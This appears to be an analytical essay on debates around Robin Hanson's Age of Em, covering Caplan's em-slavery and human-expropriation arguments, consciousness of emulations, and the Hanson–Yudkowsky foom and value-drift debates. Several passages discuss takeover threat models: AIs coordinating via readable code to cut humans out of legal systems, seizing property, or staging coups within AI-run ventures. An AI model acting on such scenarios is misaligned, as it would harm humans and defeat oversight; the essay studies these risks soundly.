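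Caplan's claim about information has a similar weakness. Peter McCluskey, who had reviewed the book, commented on Econlib that a human owner who checked on ordinary ems once a day would find that years had passed for them. He compared them to sailors on the longest voyages of past centuries. An owner can't judge how well a lawyer is handling a three-year negotiation from the number of contracts the lawyer can draft in an hour. Em supervisors could watch more closely, but somebody would have to motivate the supervisors. Caplan's method would work best on spurs, because an owner could compare thousands of them at the same job. This is a large exception, because Hanson expects spurs to do most em work.

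A reader commenting on *The Future of Slavery* added that low wages would leave little to gain from owning ems. An owner gains whatever a free em would have earned above the cost of its hardware. If hardware costs $1 an hour and free lawyers earn $1.10, owning one brings in at most ten cents an hour. Guards or a 9% drop in the lawyer's output could easily cost that much. But Hanson's range allows wages of up to about four times the cost of hardware. At $4 an hour the owner gains $3, and slavery would still be profitable if the lawyer did half as much work. A legal limit on copying would keep wages up, but it would also make ems more worth stealing.

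Low wages would not protect ems from slavery if fear made them more productive. An enslaved lawyer who drafted 10% more contracts out of fear would put free lawyers out of work, just as a more talented one would. The effect of fear probably differs from job to job, and Hanson accepts that full control of workers would be more efficient in some jobs.

### Whether employers would want robots

Caplan thinks owners would rarely need to carry out their threats, because they would copy people who obey anyway. Owners would prefer docile slaves because torturing slaves is expensive. He notes that American slave owners sent rebellious slaves to "breakers" for the same reason.

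In *My Caplan Turing Test*, Hanson replies that docility could outweigh every other quality only if rebellions were frequent and expensive. In that case, owners would have a good reason to use free workers rather than slaves. He says that docility correlates with agreeableness, which helps in most jobs, but more strongly with neuroticism, which makes people less productive. He also argues that the world's best-paid actors, musicians, athletes and writers are not docile, although audiences can choose from everyone alive. This example is weaker, since audiences do not have to manage a singer, and singers can walk out.

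Caplan (2016) also said that if he was right that ems would be robot-like slaves, at least 90% of the book's details were wrong. Hanson challenged him to check five random pages. In *Hanson's Predictions*, Caplan did so and lowered his estimate to 80%. He rejected the book's prediction of clans, for example, because "Humans own ems, ems own nothing," so ems would belong to their owners' teams.

In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson set aside four of Caplan's comments, two of them as misreadings, and counted 12 of the remaining 19 (63%) as disagreements. Half of the 12 depended on ems being like robots. Five pages are a small sample, and both judges had a stake in the result. But Hanson is right in *My Questions For Bryan* that many of his forecasts do not depend on personality, since slaves could also crowd into a few cities, work as spurs and share the cost of one copy's training.

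Hanson's forecasts of what ems would love, believe and take pride in depend on personality much more than his economic forecasts do. He needs to predict what ems would value to call their world good, so Caplan's objection threatens that judgment more than it threatens his economics.

### The danger to biological humans

Humans in Hanson's forecast own a great deal and do almost no work, so ems might be tempted to take their property. Hanson compares these humans to retirees. People today do not kill retirees and take their savings, partly because that would endanger the legal and financial system everyone relies on, and partly because they have personal ties to retirees. He admits that workers today expect to retire, whereas ems do not expect to become human. But ems would have their own retirees, who would be vulnerable in similar ways.

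Caplan replied in *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* that many generations of ems would pass in one human year, so a small risk in each would add up. He calculated that a 0.5% chance of expropriation per generation gives around 40% per calendar year. If the risk is the same in every generation, and independent of what happened before, the chance over *n* generations is

1 − 0.995ⁿ

The table applies this to kilo-ems, which experience 1,000 years in each calendar year.

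| Length of an em generation | Generations per calendar year | Chance in one year | Chance in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 100 | 39% | 63% |
| 25 years | 40 | 18% | 33% |
| 100 years | 10 | 5% | 10% |

Caplan's figure of 40% requires about 100 generations a year. Kilo-ems with 25-year generations, like those of humans, would have only 40, and the chance would be about 18%. His figure would be right for ems running two and a half times as fast.

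The result depends even more on the 0.5% risk per generation, which Caplan chose as an illustration. At that rate, humans would have an even chance of keeping their property for about 3,500 subjective years. Hardly any group in history has kept its wealth that long, so the true risk might be much higher. If it were 5% per generation, humans would have an 87% chance of losing their property in the first calendar year.

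On the other hand, the generations would not be independent. If the first ten respected human property because the courts worked, the eleventh probably would too. Hanson also expects humans' share of the world's wealth to shrink, which would leave ems less to gain by taking it. But Caplan, in *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, expects the risk to rise as ems develop a separate identity and humans contribute nothing to the economy.

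Hanson did not dispute the arithmetic. He answered that he had offered "a reasonable hope", which is not the same as telling people not to worry. According to Caplan (2016), in a debate at the Soho Forum in New York that October, Hanson gave a 30% chance that ems would exterminate humanity within a year. Hanson later commented that he had meant at most 30%. Even that is a high estimate from someone who thinks well of the em world. Expropriation might be nearly as deadly, since Hanson says in the book that humans without assets, charity or government help would probably starve.

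Caplan is not worried and still hopes for an em era, although he thinks it astronomically unlikely. He sees a danger only if ems are like people. If they are like robots, he expects humans to stay in charge and enjoy the wealth. In his forecast, the docility that would make ems easy to enslave would also keep humans safe. If he is wrong about that docility, the mistake could be fatal for humans, because they would have enslaved and tortured a huge population of very fast minds that could resent it.

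### Whether ems could make up for the loss of humanity

Caplan wrote on Econlib that human extinction would be the worst thing that ever happened, and that even an infinite number of ems would not make it less of a disaster. He was sure Hanson would be horrified to watch robots kill everyone he knew, and could not see why this horror did not affect Hanson's view of the distant future. Hanson replied that Caplan's position makes sense only to people who think a creature must contain many atoms with eight protons (oxygen) to have moral value, a view he called "a bizarrely numerological moral theory".

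That caricatures Caplan, whose position rests on consciousness. In a later Econlib post, he argued that people can observe only their own feelings and must infer everyone else's. A diary can express love and grief without feeling either, so a machine's claim to be in pain doesn't show that it is. If AIs feel nothing, he wrote, preferring trillions of them to humanity might be the greatest moral error ever made.

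A diary is a poor comparison for an em, because nothing happens inside a diary that resembles what happens in a brain. Caplan made a better argument in *A Philosophical Bet*, during a 2009 exchange with Hanson. He pointed out that a real brain could be poured over a fire to put it out, and a simulated brain could not. Feeling might likewise need the biological material. But some things do survive simulation, since a simulated calculator really adds. The disagreement is about whether feeling survives simulation, as addition does, or depends on the physical material, as putting out a fire does.

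In *Philosophy Kills*, Hanson takes the second view. He argues that a mind consists of the signals its parts send each other. The body constantly replaces those parts without anyone noticing, so new parts that sent the same signals should make no difference. A reader on Econlib asked Caplan when consciousness would disappear if engineers replaced a brain with an emulation one neuron at a time. The question is hard for Caplan because the person would keep insisting that nothing had changed. But this doesn't prove Hanson right, since an em that had lost all feeling would insist on the same thing.

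Both men's conclusions are very sensitive to how likely ems are to be conscious. If there are a trillion ems and Caplan is 99% sure that they feel nothing, the expected number of conscious slaves is still ten billion, more than the number of humans alive today. Caplan concedes that if ems are conscious, their lives would be "hard, if not hellish", so he would have to be extremely confident that they aren't to welcome the world he predicts. Hanson gives a rating of 4.9 out of 10 to a future in which biological humans die out and ems survive. That rating requires him to be fairly sure that ems are conscious, because if they feel nothing, there is nobody left for the future to be good for.

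Consciousness would give ems a strong claim to decent treatment, but killing eight billion people would still be a terrible wrong, however many happy ems came afterwards. It also would not make ems our descendants. Caplan complained that Hanson uses that word for ems, when nearly everyone would use it for future biological humans, and that biological humans get only about 2% of the book. Hanson answered that very little happens to biological humans in an era that lasts a year or two. Caplan found this bizarre, since by Hanson's own account humans would become immensely rich and stop working almost overnight.

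A commenter on Econlib named Jared suggested a case that separates the death of people from the end of the species. Everyone wakes up tomorrow as an em, with the same mind and a cheap robot body. No biological humans remain, but everyone's memories and friendships continue. Readers who find this only mildly disturbing care more about people than about biology, and might accept ems as descendants if the change were peaceful. Caplan would presumably say that everyone had died in the night, since he told Hanson years earlier that an upload is "merely a simulation" of the person.

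## What Hanson and Yudkowsky said about changing values in the foom debate

Caplan was not the first to ask how Hanson could be so calm about human extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky had asked him something similar eight years earlier. Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate on Overcoming Bias in late 2008 was mostly about how AI would develop, but for about a week in December they also argued about what would make the future worth having.

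### The two forecasts

In November 2008, Hanson (2008) put the chance of a foom, the sudden rise of one AI to overwhelming power, at less than 1%. He meant a hand-coded AI, which programmers write instead of copying a brain. He thought Yudkowsky put the chance at over 10%. In his reply, Yudkowsky did not dispute the figure but said that I. J. Good had proposed the idea long before him.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed more about how far one team could get ahead than about speed. Yudkowsky wrote that his argument would still hold if a foom took two years, which is about as long as Hanson expects the whole em era to last. Hanson relied on research on innovation, in which economists have found that most progress comes from many small improvements that spread between competitors. Yudkowsky thought that a mind able to redesign itself was too new for this research to help much, and that the only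 event of similar importance was the origin of life.

Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed ems when they debated in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in 2011. Yudkowsky mentioned an analysis in which Carl Shulman suggested that a firm whose ems ran 10% faster would soon control the entire market. Hanson replied that being 10% better at one thing is not usually a huge advantage. Yudkowsky agreed that this is true in practice, but only because real markets are inefficient.

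Hanson's answer is in tension with his forecast that small differences in productivity would give a thousand clans most of the work. He could reply that the best lawyers would still need engineers and managers from other clans, so no clan would win every market at once.

### Hanson's two visions

In *Two Visions of Heritage*, published on 9 December 2008, Hanson tried to find the root of his disagreement with Yudkowsky. He saw humanity's heritage as a huge stock of innovations in the design of cells and minds and in the habits of foragers, farmers and industrial workers. He thought competition had produced most of these innovations piece by piece, and that they carried values as well as beliefs.

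Newer parts of this heritage grow faster than older ones, so people switch to them when they can, as hunters once switched to farming. Hanson thought people might replace their biological brains with computer hardware within a century and become ems. Ems would rely much less on what they had inherited from biology and farming, but would keep human minds and industrial habits. Later, somebody might make AIs by moving the contents of those minds into new designs. Hanson expected beliefs and values to keep changing throughout.

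In this vision nobody chooses the values of the future. The main thing people can do for their descendants is avoid disasters, so that the stock of innovations survives and keeps growing. Some people alive today might live on as ems at the margins of a society they no longer influence.

Hanson then described what he took to be Yudkowsky's vision, in deliberately biblical language. In it, a small team of geniuses, probably already alive, creates an AI that takes over the world and becomes "a God to rule us all". If the team is wise, this God forever loves what the team told it to love, and if not, the universe becomes a horror. Almost everything else humanity has inherited can disappear, unless the team told the AI to love that too.

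### What Yudkowsky asked

Yudkowsky said this did not represent his views "even poorly", but spent most of his comment on Hanson's own vision. He remarked that Hanson did not seem very upset that values would change. He asked Hanson for an example of a change that might happen, and asked whether there were any he would refuse to accept or consider an overwhelming disaster.

He also asked Hanson what good thing the future would still contain if almost nobody in it valued that thing for its own sake. If the answer was nothing, he wrote, Hanson had described "a universe empty of value", and people should take almost any risk to prevent it.

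Music exists largely because people like it and work to produce it. If later minds did not care about music, they would probably make it only if it were useful for something else. The same applies to friendship, knowledge and kindness.

Hanson answered that he was describing the universe as it is, not as he wanted it to be. His example of a future change in values was ems who are only mildly upset at death when many other recent copies are still alive. He said he could see why ems would feel this way, and that it "doesn't seem a terrible thing to me".

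This gave Yudkowsky the example he had asked for, but it left open which changes Hanson would refuse. The example was also an easy case, since an em that doesn't much mind the end of one copy can still love its friends and enjoy its work. Yudkowsky was asking about agents who might care about nothing that people care about.

Hanson could have given a better answer, which is that if happiness makes workers more productive, competition could make it common even if nobody with power tries to create it. This answer works only while happiness helps production, and it does not cover good things that have no commercial use.

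Hanson came closer to answering in 2025, after Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In Hanson's paraphrase, they argue that nobody can tell from an AI's training what it will want once it is powerful, and that very few possible minds feel joy or are valuable in any other way. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) replied that this argument would condemn any descendants who had changed through selection or training, not just AIs. He also thought joy was probably common.

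If joy is common, a future could be good even if its inhabitants wanted very different things from us. Hanson offered no argument in the review that joy is common. He hardly needs one for ems, because they would inherit whatever produces joy in people, but for AIs with entirely new designs the claim is little more than a guess.

Some people told Hanson that AI differs from other descendants because it might change faster. He answered that culture also changes human values fairly quickly, and that he did not see why calendar time should matter more than how much the minds involved experience. By this measure, a thousand subjective years of change among kilo-ems is no more alarming than a thousand years of human history. But kilo-ems would live through those years in one calendar year, leaving biological humans very little time to respond to a change they disliked.

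Two readers of Hanson's review disagreed about how predictable such changes are. Falk Lieder thought one could have predicted that people would like ice cream, because evolution gave them a rough detector for useful food and ice cream triggers it. Erich Grunewald replied that this does not explain poetry, chess or monasticism, which would have been almost impossible to predict from natural selection. His examples support Yudkowsky's claim that values can end up far from whatever produced them. They also support Hanson a little, because most people are glad that poetry exists even though evolution wasn't directed at producing it.

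### Whether Yudkowsky's plan would impose one team's values

Yudkowsky set out his position on 11 December in *What I Think, If Not Why*. He expected that if researchers with shallow insight started a foom, their AI would at first improve itself haphazardly, and its values might drift. Eventually it would become clever enough to guarantee that further improvements would not change its values, and it would then keep whatever values it had for ever. He wanted researchers to build a "Friendly AI" instead, which would have such a guarantee before it made any changes that might affect its values.

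Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected values to drift. Hanson thought the drift would continue as innovations accumulated, while Yudkowsky thought a foom would end it, whether the result was good or bad.

Yudkowsky objected most strongly to the idea that the builders would give the AI their own values. He said they would not program it to promote libertarianism, socialism or even happiness. Under his plan, which he called coherent extrapolated volition, the AI would work out which values people throughout the human species might settle on after reflection, look for whatever had the most coherent support among them, and rewrite itself to act on that.

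Yudkowsky described himself as strongly individualistic. He hoped a good superintelligence would set up a world with better rules and then fade into the background, "silent as the laws of Nature once were". But he said he could not program even this hope directly into a Friendly AI, because it was only one person's opinion.

Hanson was not persuaded, and answered that "even very meta loves are loves". A man might love Suzy, or he might love whichever woman a panel of judges selects, but either way the love is his. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to love the result of a process he had chosen. Hanson accepted that this might be a superior love, but said many people would see the attempt to build such an AI as "an act of war against them".

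Yudkowsky replied that sharing a pie among three people is morally better than grabbing the whole pie, even though a person who does either is acting on their own values. He said that treating the two as equivalent would be like calling George Washington a tyrant who happened to want democracy.

Yudkowsky is right that trying to be fair is different from seizing power for oneself. Hanson's point about consent is harder to answer, because most people would have no say in the process or in whether to start it. The process would also consult only humans, whereas in Hanson's forecast nearly all the minds that ever live would be ems or later AIs. People at the start would therefore set the rules for a far larger number of descendants.

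But Yudkowsky's plan might not preserve today's customs, since people might decide after reflection that they want their descendants to change. If they decided after that reflection to welcome ems, an AI built to the plan should allow the em world to happen.

In *Not Taking Over the World*, published four days later, Yudkowsky asked how Hanson would avoid taking over the world if somebody gave him unlimited power. He argued that doing nothing would also be a choice, because it would leave sick people sick and poor people poor. Yudkowsky agreed that anyone who feared they might destroy the world should leave the power unused, but he did not think this was the best use of it.

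Yudkowsky also imagined that the builders could make an AI certain to have no feelings. They could not then excuse a bad outcome by saying humanity had "passed on the torch", because they would not have created anybody to pass it to. This challenges any general rule that people should let their successors choose the future. It is a weaker objection to Hanson's acceptance of ems, because he regards them as people. Hanson also thought it very unlikely that one team would ever hold such power.

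### Takeoffs that are not local

Yudkowsky would still have been worried if Hanson had convinced him that no single AI would take over. In *Are AIs Homo Economicus?*, also from 9 December, Hanson responded to Yudkowsky's claim that an economy of genuinely selfish humans would fall apart or need vastly more policing. Hanson said that economists understand well how selfish creatures can cooperate, and that a global economy would survive with somewhat more policing. He supposed that Yudkowsky's doubts about this were why he feared even takeoffs involving many AIs.

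Yudkowsky's reason was nearly the opposite. He had been talking about selfish humans, who have limited attention and cannot easily check whether the people they hire are cheating them, but AIs could watch all their investments at once and read their advisers' source code. He feared a takeoff spread across many AIs because they would cooperate easily and could agree to "cut the legacy humans out of their legal systems".

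Hanson expected a milder outcome. In *Two Visions of Heritage* he argued that future societies would not enforce property rights that gave most of the world's income to a few survivors from an earlier age, but probably would enforce limited rights, such as rights to land or sunlight, to keep the peace among themselves. Survivors would then receive a tiny fraction of a vast income, which would be plenty to live on. For example, if the economy doubled every month for two years, one ten-thousandth of its income would be about 1,700 times the whole world's income today.

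Yudkowsky asked Hanson to explain step by step how a poor majority of AIs would reject a legal system that favoured the survivors, and what they would be thinking as they did so. Hanson said he would consider writing a post about it.

Both men thus expected AIs to ignore large human claims, but they disagreed about whether AIs would respect small ones. Hanson's argument depends on AIs fearing that taking human property would make their own less safe. AIs that could read one another's code might not have this fear, since they could check that all of them intended to rob only humans. Ems would find this harder to check, because nobody would understand a copied brain well enough to read its plans. Yudkowsky's worry is therefore stronger for AIs than for ems. But AIs would gain very little by taking one ten-thousandth of the world's income, so even a slight reluctance to break the law might protect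 that share.

At the end of the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky listed several matters he and Hanson had not discussed, including whether the outcome would be bad for humans. He said that even a takeoff shared among many AIs would leave behind the people whose biological brains nobody could upgrade.

### Whether Hanson thought poverty was proper

In June 2012 Yudkowsky complained about "reference class tennis", his name for arguments in which each person picks a favourite historical comparison and insists that the future must resemble it. He gave Hanson as one example. According to Yudkowsky, Hanson's "one true analogy" was with the farming and industrial revolutions, which led Hanson to expect large numbers of AIs competing at living standards close to the bare minimum. Yudkowsky added that Hanson considered this so inevitable, and so consistent with "The Way Things Should Be", that it was not worth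 fighting.

Hanson quoted the passage in February 2013, in *Foom Debate, Again*, and said it did not describe his position well. He denied believing in one true analogy or a hidden law that makes all such transitions alike. He treated the arrival of humans, farming and industry as useful but weak evidence. He thought that together they suggested that large jumps in growth are very rare, that each jump has spread its gains more equally than the last, and that better ways of sharing innovations caused the jumps.

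Hanson's reply was about method. He rejected the description as a whole, but did not separately answer the charge that he thought bare-minimum living standards were right.

Hanson's other statements support part of what Yudkowsky said. He has argued that people cannot choose whether to have ems, other AI or neither, which is close to calling the broad outcome inevitable. But he also told Stuart Armstrong, who dreaded such a future, that his forecasts could help Armstrong find policies that would push events in a better direction. In 1994 he had proposed taxing copies to help people who lost out.

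Yudkowsky was less accurate about Hanson's values. Hanson likes the em world because it would contain many lives worth living. He accepts low wages as a result of competition but does not consider them good in themselves. He does not expect low wages to make ems miserable, though someone who does may see little difference between accepting the wages and approving of them.

### The comic-book plot

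Hanson was already mocking the foom story in his closing remarks at Jane Street in 2011. He compared it to fiction in which an evil genius in a basement laboratory takes over the world unless James Bond sneaks in and listens to a long speech. He also said that he respected Yudkowsky greatly, that the danger might be real and that somebody should be working on it.

Hanson was less generous in *The Age of Em*, where he likens foom to a comic book. In his version, a lone genius has a flash of insight and builds an AI in a secret lair. The AI makes itself into a super-genius, invents super-weapons and takes over the world. The passage ends with a villain's laugh, "Bwa ha ha."

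In his Slate Star Codex review, Scott Alexander said he was "a little bit offended" by Hanson's dismissal of this scenario. He wrote that in a book full of weird ideas, this was the only one Hanson rejected as too weird, and the only point at which Hanson showed anything like emotion. Alexander argued that, without the words "genius" and "supervillain", the scenario is that some group, perhaps Google or a university, builds an AI that can edit its own source code, and its intelligence then grows exponentially. He thought it strange for Hanson to call this absurd just after discussing the sex lives of emulated people in millimetre-tall robots.

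Hanson did not address this complaint in his reply to the review. He said that Alexander accepted nearly everything within the book's main focus and disagreed on two side topics: how likely ems were to come first and how valuable their civilisation would be. He spent most of the reply on the second topic.

Alexander was right about the tone, because a forecast can sound like a comic book and still be true. But his claim that a sudden leap in intelligence is no weirder than a transition to ems within a year or two compares only their speed. Hanson's more serious objection was that one team would have to get far ahead of everyone else, and Alexander does not explain how it would in his plainer version of the story.

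The villain in the joke also misrepresents what Yudkowsky feared, which was an AI that would do harm by pursuing values its makers never meant to give it, not one that set out to do harm like a comic-book villain. He had written in 2008 that his story "isn't about good versus evil", and that good intentions are common and easy to have.

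## How far the foom disagreement is about values and how far about forecasts

The em world helps separate Hanson's and Yudkowsky's forecasts from their values. The em era is about as short as a slow foom, but no single project takes over. Trillions of workers and many competing firms share the growth, and every worker starts as a copy of a human mind. This world should reassure someone who fears only a foom. Anyone who accepts Hanson's description and still thinks the em world would be bad must disagree with him about values.

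Hanson says in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, on Overcoming Bias, that most people are vaguely optimistic about the future until somebody describes a distant one in plausible detail, which makes them deeply uncomfortable. He gives *The Age of Em* as an example. He thinks language models such as ChatGPT had the same effect on far more people, because they made one such future easier to believe in.

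Discomfort alone doesn't show a difference in values, since people may think the description is wrong. It is more useful to look at critics who have given both a forecast and a judgment.

### Four people and two questions

| | What he expects | How he judges descendants with changed values |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Many competing ems or AIs. In 2008 he put the chance of a foom below 1%. | Accepts large changes, and thinks a world full of lives worth living is good |
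| Yudkowsky | One AI could overtake everyone else, and many AIs together could also push humans aside. | Accepts changes that people would endorse after reflection, but thinks other changes could leave nothing of value |
| Alexander | Takes a sudden takeover seriously, and also expects slow competition to strip ems of human traits. | Thinks even happy ems would be a bad replacement for us, though he would accept some AI successors |
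| Caplan | Not worried about a takeover. If ems ever arrive, he expects them to be docile property. | Thinks no number of ems could make up for human extinction |

Hanson and Caplan are the furthest apart in their judgments, even though neither expects an AI to seize the world, so people's judgments don't simply follow their forecasts. Hanson rated the future only 0.1 points out of 10 lower if biological humans died out a year after ems arrived, whereas Caplan wrote that human extinction would be the worst thing that had ever happened.

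Yudkowsky and Alexander also differ about values, although both take a sudden takeover seriously. Yudkowsky would let human customs change beyond recognition if people would want this after careful thought. In his review of the book, Alexander was willing to defend values he admitted were provincial and arbitrary.

Caplan and Hanson disagree partly about values and partly about what produces consciousness, a question that has nothing to do with how fast AI improves. Caplan doubts that ems would feel anything. If he became convinced that they did, he would have much less reason to dismiss them, though he might still mourn humanity.

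Alexander's objection to even happy ems is a better test, because more evidence about AI progress could not answer it.

None of the four both expects a foom and would welcome whatever came out of it. Only Caplan dismisses a takeover and still cares a great deal about which minds survive. His example shows that the forecast and the values don't always go together, but four writers who have argued with each other for years are not enough to show how common such exceptions are.

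### Whether a gradual takeoff would be reassuring

Suppose two people agree that a sudden takeover would be a loss of 100, on some scale of how bad things could get. They disagree about gradual change, in which many ems or AIs slowly replace us and end up with different values. One thinks this would be a loss of 5, and the other thinks it would be a loss of 80. If *p* is the chance that the takeover is sudden, each person's expected loss is

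*p* × 100 + (1 − *p*) × loss from gradual change

The table shows what happens if new evidence persuades both of them that a sudden takeover is very unlikely.

| Loss from gradual change | Expected loss if *p* is 50% | Expected loss if *p* is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 52.5 | about 6 |
| 80 | 90 | about 80 |

The evidence removes almost 90% of the first person's worry and about 11% of the second's. Hanson resembles the first person, except that he would probably count gradual change as a gain, while a critic who cares which values survive resembles the second. Even if Hanson completely won the argument about foom, that critic would still have most of their original reason to worry.

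A gradual takeoff might reassure the critic more if it gave people time to influence the result. But an em era of a year or two would give them little time, and Hanson thinks it would be wrong for people to tightly control their descendants' values even if they could.

Hanson makes his own version of the comparison on Overcoming Bias. He assumes that human culture is very flexible, that it has changed greatly over the past 100,000 years at roughly the pace of technology, and that this pace will rise more than fifty-fold in the next century or so. If so, our descendants will soon have very different values even without AI. Some of them may be alive while we are and be more powerful than us.

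Hanson sees only three main differences between this future and a foom. In a foom, the descendants are machines, the change happens faster, and a single AI is less likely than a whole society to respect the property of obsolete humans. A reader replied that he had left out an important difference, that in a foom everybody dies. Hanson admitted that peaceful retirement for humans is "far from assured" if a decade brings as much cultural change as a thousand years does now.

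Hanson concludes that people who accept ordinary cultural change should be calmer about AI. But someone horrified by what AIs might value could just as reasonably take his comparison as a reason to be horrified by what humans might come to value too.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replied to Hanson's criticisms in a 2024 essay. He considered a case in which human values drift, without any AI, until the future is worthless by our standards. In that case, he argued, anyone who wants the future to have value has a reason to exert more control over it.

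Hanson often asks whether we are glad that our ancestors did not fix our values. Carlsmith answered that this is a poor test, because nearly everyone is glad to have been created with their own values. If we accidentally created beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they too would be glad that we hadn't interfered. Carlsmith thought it better to ask whether our ancestors would approve after reflection. Zvi Mowshowitz had told Hanson that an average ancient Greek would.

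Hanson cannot easily use that answer, because he thinks reason has had only a modest influence on how values change. On his account, the ancient Greeks might understand our world fully and still be horrified by it. Carlsmith asked why we should welcome a future that would horrify us even if we understood it fully.

Hanson could reply that a future can be good for the people in it whether or not we would approve of them. He relies on much the same idea when he counts ems' lives as worth living, and this is a value judgment that no forecast can confirm. Carlsmith remained uncomfortable about trying to control what future people care about, and in the next essay in his series he repeated that Hanson had a real point.

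### Where they still disagree about facts

Critics of the em world often judge a different future from the one Hanson forecasts. Alexander expects employers to drug ems until they can think only about work, and Caplan expects owners to enslave them. If either is right, Hanson might condemn the result too, since he cares whether ems' lives are worth living. So a critic clearly disagrees with him about values only if they object to the ems he describes.

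Hanson's calm about AI also depends on forecasts. In March 2023 he compared controlling AIs to controlling the people who run large organisations. Managers and politicians already keep some benefits that should go to owners or citizens. Hanson thought AIs might take two to four times as much, which people could tolerate in a rich and growing economy. He expected some AI-run ventures to suffer the equivalent of a coup, but each would be only a small part of the world.

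Carlsmith doubted that laws would keep protecting humans once AIs held most of the hard power. When a manager robs a company today, the police and courts are usually independent of that manager. They would offer less protection if the manager were an AI and similar AIs ran the police and courts. One of Carlsmith's readers answered that AIs might never act as a group, just as clever people do not band together against everyone else. Another replied that even if AIs did not band together, the result for humans could be much the same unless many of the AIs had goals that favoured humans.

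Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagree about how long people could influence AIs. In his reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, Hanson doubted that all influence must come early, and suggested that people might instead have a long period to see how AIs behave and reward the behaviour they like. This disagreement is about facts, and experience with AI could eventually settle it.

A reader can also accept ems without accepting other AIs, because an em inherits whatever makes the person it was copied from capable of joy or friendship. Hanson has acknowledged that an AI not based on a brain could in principle have any values, though he expects early ones to resemble us because they will do jobs that people used to do.

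In Quillette he went further and called such AIs "literally our descendants". He argued that for at least the last ten thousand years, people have passed on most of what shapes their behaviour through culture rather than DNA. Developers are now giving AIs human tendencies such as laughter, love, art and a taste for liberty, and those AIs should pass these on to the AIs they help build. He also argued that evolution favours instincts to support one's descendants, even very strange descendants, so fighting the AIs would be an evolutionary mistake.

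That is a weak reason to want AI descendants, because people often reject what evolution favours, for example by using contraception. The argument about culture is better, but it depends on AIs acquiring human values rather than just learning to express them. Carlsmith thought Hanson moved too quickly from claiming that companies will train AIs to fit into a human economy to claiming that AIs will share human values.

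### Whether values shape forecasts

Values and forecasts are hard to separate when each may influence the other. In 2023 Hanson recorded conversations about AI risk with more than a dozen people. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, on Overcoming Bias, he judged that the best single explanation of their disagreements was that some people "other" AIs more, meaning that they divide the world into humans and machines and take the humans' side.

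According to Hanson, these people also tend to expect AIs to be more selfish and deceptive, to change faster, and to be better at organising a revolt. They are more likely to doubt that AIs have feelings or that their experiences matter. He said it would be puzzling for so many separate opinions to go together unless partiality was the cause.

But one factual belief could produce most of the same pattern. Someone who thinks training gives engineers little control over what an AI wants will expect AIs to be stranger, less honest and more dangerous than future humans. Hanson accepted that seeing differences can lead people to take sides, and that the reverse can happen too. He also said that being on the autistic spectrum probably makes him more tolerant of unusual ways of thinking.

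Hanson found some support in a study by Ezra Karger and Philip Tetlock, who compared AI experts with "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. The median expert gave a 3.9% chance that AI would kill nearly everyone by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Hanson had heard a rumour that the researchers studied four dangers, and that AI was the only one on which long discussion failed to narrow the gap. That might mean that something other than evidence divides the two groups, or that they had very little evidence that could change anyone's mind.

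Carlsmith rejected part of Hanson's charge of prejudice, saying that committed worriers such as Yudkowsky are generally happy to care about AIs' welfare and do not mind that they run on silicon. He also pointed out that some differences are worth fearing, such as a neighbour's wish to murder you. The charge therefore fits Caplan, who doubts that a machine can feel, better than it fits Yudkowsky.

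### Whether Hanson's tolerance has narrowed

Yudkowsky has become much more alarmed since 2008. By 2023 he was calling for an indefinite worldwide halt to AI research, and Quillette quotes his view that the most likely result of building superhuman AI is that "literally everyone on Earth will die". Hanson now worries a great deal about values changing, but mainly human values.

Hanson calls the problem cultural drift. In his interview with Ivan, *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, he said that in 1700 the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, each with perhaps a thousand people living close to starvation. A culture that adopted harmful customs soon shrank, and its neighbours absorbed it. Governments later merged these cultures into one or two hundred nations, and educated elites everywhere now share many of the same norms. With so few cultures left, and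 all of them rich enough to survive their mistakes, harmful norms can spread unchecked.

Hanson's main evidence is falling birth rates, which he expects to shrink the population and eventually bring innovation almost to a halt. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* notes that his work had taken on a darker tone, though its writer had long thought of him as extremely optimistic.

This worry has made Hanson keener on digital minds. In *Don't Enslave Digital Minds*, on Overcoming Bias, he argues that a competitive economy of ems or AIs would bring back strong selection between cultures, because groups with unproductive norms would fail. He says people should be "eager, not reluctant" to have such a world, including its Malthusian wages.

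In *The Age of Em*, low wages were mostly a side effect of copying. Hanson now sees them as part of the appeal of digital minds, because people living close to subsistence suffer heavily when their norms are bad. Yudkowsky complained in 2012 that Hanson thought bare-minimum living standards were right. That was unfair at the time but is closer to Hanson's later position, though he still wants poverty only for its effects.

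The same post calls it inexplicable that some people expect digital minds to exterminate humans. That is odd, because in 2016 Hanson himself gave ems up to a 30% chance of doing so within a year.

In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson also fears that people who love AIs too much will shield them from capitalism, and that people who hate them too much will force them to copy human culture. He hopes people will instead see AIs as "neither sacred nor Satanic". So he wants AIs to be free to choose their own cultures and to bear the consequences if they choose badly.

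Vasco Grilo's reply to Hanson's 2025 review suggests a difficulty with this. It quotes an essay in which Maarten Boudry compares AIs to dogs. Breeders have made most dogs gentle by deciding which ones reproduce, and companies similarly decide which AIs to develop. Boudry considers an animal domesticated while humans control its reproduction and feral once they don't. In the economy Hanson wants, digital minds would be created wherever they were profitable and could choose how to live. Human preferences would then have much less influence on which minds became common, so the comparison with dogs would give little reason to expect those minds to be gentle.

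Hanson's tolerance of value change has limits. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, on Overcoming Bias, he says we should accept digital minds' values changing about as much as human values would have changed without digital minds. He does not mind if the change happens faster, but his rule gives no clear reason to accept an AI whose values moved much further than human values ever would, which is the case that worries Yudkowsky most.

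More recently, Hanson has said that he wants to stop later civilisations from discarding cherished parts of our culture. In the Overcoming Bias discussion of this idea, a commenter who is evidently Hanson replied that he wants to allow a lot of change while preserving some things. Another commenter thought Hanson cared about preserving open intellectual inquiry but not liberty or democracy.

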